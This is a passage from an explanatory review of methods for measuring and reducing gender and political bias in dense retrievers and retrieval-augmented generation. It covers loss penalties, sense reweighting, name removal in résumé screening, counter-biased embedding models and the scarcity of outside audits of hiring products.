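Li, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Debiasing Neural Retrieval via In-batch Balancing Regularization*, instead added a penalty to the loss of a dense retriever. The penalty grows if the model ranks relevant passages about men more accurately than relevant passages about women, or the reverse. They tried two versions, and only the second accounts for how much accuracy varies within each group.

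A third approach avoids retraining for fairness. Afzali, Velae and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture*, built a reranker on a language model that represents each word as a weighted sum of several "sense" vectors. They halved the weight of the two senses that best separate words like "he" and "she".

| Method | Measure of bias | Before | After | Search quality |
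|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, four-layer BERT | Fairness score (higher is fairer) | 0.854 | 0.931 | MRR fell from 0.216 to 0.160 |
| First penalty, two-layer BERT | Gap in accuracy | 0.005 | 0.034 | Recall fell from 0.357 to 0.238 |
| Second penalty, two-layer BERT | Gap in accuracy | 0.005 | 0.001 | Recall fell from 0.357 to 0.349 |
| Second penalty, four-layer BERT | Gap in accuracy | 0.043 | 0.000 | Recall fell from 0.429 to 0.365 |
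| Gender senses halved | Imbalance of gendered words in the top ten | 0.064 | 0.053 | MRR fell from 0.334 to 0.325 |

The first row shows the fairest version of the model. Rekabsaz and colleagues saved many versions during training, and one chosen to balance fairness and search quality was significantly fairer without being significantly worse at search. The results for the penalties are less reliable because the final evaluation used only 126 queries, so the drop in recall from 0.357 to 0.349 amounts to a single query. The first penalty made both fairness and search worse in the smaller model.

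A penalty can also reduce bias on one measure while increasing it on another. In the four-layer model, the second penalty eliminated the gap in accuracy but slightly increased the imbalance of gendered words in the top ten. In Afzali and colleagues' study, BM25, which involves no training, had an imbalance of 0.062, about the same as their uncorrected model. Much of the imbalance presumably comes from the collection, so changing a model's associations would not remove all of it.

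Alternatives include balanced training data, which worked well against position bias, and steering gender heads, which Chen and colleagues tried. None of the three studies in the table compared the backbone with the finished model, so they don't show whether the bias they reduced was inherited.

### Removing names and other cues

The simplest remedy is to delete the name before embedding a résumé. Two résumés that differ only in the name then become identical and get the same score, whatever the source of the bias, so a name audit of the system would find no gap.

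Other cues to gender remain. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* points to word choice and writing style, and a résumé may also mention a women's college or a netball club. Several weak cues can together be strong evidence of gender. If men and women are equally common and a résumé contains five independent cues, each twice as common among women, the odds that the applicant is a woman are 32 to 1, a probability of about 97%.

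Deleting more words has had mixed results. In a pilot study, Rekabsaz and colleagues removed gendered words from queries and passages, but the rankings did not become fairer. They cite earlier work in which similar deletions made an occupation classifier considerably fairer, and Baksi and colleagues found the same. For dialect, the equivalent remedy is to translate the query into mainstream English, which helped only some of the retrievers Tang and colleagues tested.

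Deletion also has a practical limit. It suits a search for accountants, but a search engine for news or biographies needs the names.

### A counter-biased model in a complete system

In retrieval-augmented generation, the user sees an answer that depends on the document collection, the embedding model and the generative model. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, measured how these parts combine. They wrote questions with many correct answers, such as "Who is a famous athlete known for breaking multiple records?", and defined bias as

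b = share of answers naming women − share naming men

The measure runs from −1 to 1. It was also applied to the first document the embedding model retrieved, and to the generative model's answers without any document. A second set of questions required a choice between a liberal and a conservative statement, where −1 means every choice was liberal and 1 means every choice was conservative.

The embedding model, GTE-base, has 109 million parameters and had a bias of −0.25 for gender and −0.43 for politics. The researchers retrained it using passages about women as positives and passages about men as negatives, or did the same with conservative and liberal passages. They varied the amount of training to produce 120 models with different degrees of bias, then combined 40 of them with six generative models.

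They found a roughly linear relationship:

system bias = s × embedding bias + generator bias + error

The sensitivity, s, measures how strongly the retrieved document influences the answer. The last column of the table gives the embedding bias that would bring the system's bias to zero.

| Generative model | Questions | Generator alone | System with GTE-base | Embedding bias needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
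| Llama 3.1 8B | Gender | −0.52 | −0.62 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Gender | −0.57 | −0.64 | 0.32 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Gender | −0.51 | −0.52 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Politics | −0.85 | −0.50 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Politics | −0.81 | −0.47 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Politics | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.22 |

With Llama 405B, raising the embedding model's gender bias from −0.25 to 0.32 would move the system's bias from −0.64 to zero, which implies a sensitivity of about 1.1. At that sensitivity, a neutral embedding model would leave the system at about −0.36, because the generative model tends to name men when the document allows either gender. The retrieved documents have to lean towards women to offset this, so a small embedding model can counteract bias in a generative model thousands of times its size.

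Neutralizing the gender bias had little effect on search quality, with the modified models scoring between 0.519 and 0.528 on BEIR, compared with 0.526 for the original. *Towards FairRAG* (2026) also found that the balance between groups in generated answers closely followed the balance in the retrieved documents. This doesn't hold for every topic. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, Gemma's political answers barely changed with the documents.

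Kim and colleagues point out that the measure includes the bias of the collection, which here came from Wikipedia, so the −0.25 for GTE-base cannot be attributed to the model's similarity scores alone. If the collection has more passages about male athletes than female ones, even a neutral model would usually retrieve a passage about a man. When the researchers varied the share of documents about men and women in a smaller collection, the system's bias changed in proportion, except with a heavily retrained embedding model. After retraining on only 172 questions, some models went from favouring men to retrieving only women in a validation test, which shows how easily developers can create a bias through training.

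### Does the counter-bias only hide the problem?

One objection is that this method leaves the first bias in place and adds a second one to hide it. A system that always named men when asked about athletes and women when asked about novelists would have an average bias of zero if both kinds of question were equally common, even though every answer followed a stereotype.

Changing the language model can also undo the balance. An embedding model tuned to neutralize Llama 8B's political answers has a bias of 0.40. If a company kept that embedding model but switched to Llama 405B, which requires an embedding bias of only 0.04 and has a sensitivity of about 1.0, the system would lean conservative by roughly 0.36. Kim and colleagues accept that developers have to choose the embedding model separately for each system, but reply that the parts of a system usually stay fixed and that small changes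 to the collection did not upset the balance.

The method is defensible for open questions with many correct answers. Naming Simone Biles is as accurate as naming a male athlete, and users are affected by the answers they get, however the system produces them. But people who search the same index directly see the counter-bias with no generative model to offset it. In hiring, the method would mean deliberately scoring one of two résumés that differ only in the name lower than the other, which is what an audit is meant to detect.

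### What is known about products in use

Kim and colleagues' results also mean that auditors can't predict a product's bias by testing only its embedding model. A hiring product may combine the model with keyword filters, a reranker and a generative model that summarizes candidates. Outsiders would have to test the whole product, and few have done so.

Rekabsaz and colleagues cite two early examples, a study of a large talent search platform and another of commercial résumé search engines. Both predate the current generation of embedding models. No comparable outside audit of a current hiring product seems to be public. Researchers have better material for testing the models themselves, including *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026), but they often can't find out which model a vendor uses.

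Some organizations test their own systems for bias. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes one such test, but the organization has not published the code, example documents or audit report. It considers outsiders' requests to inspect them case by case. An applicant whom such a system ranks too low therefore has little chance of finding out, and even less chance of learning whether the embedding model or another part of the product was the cause.
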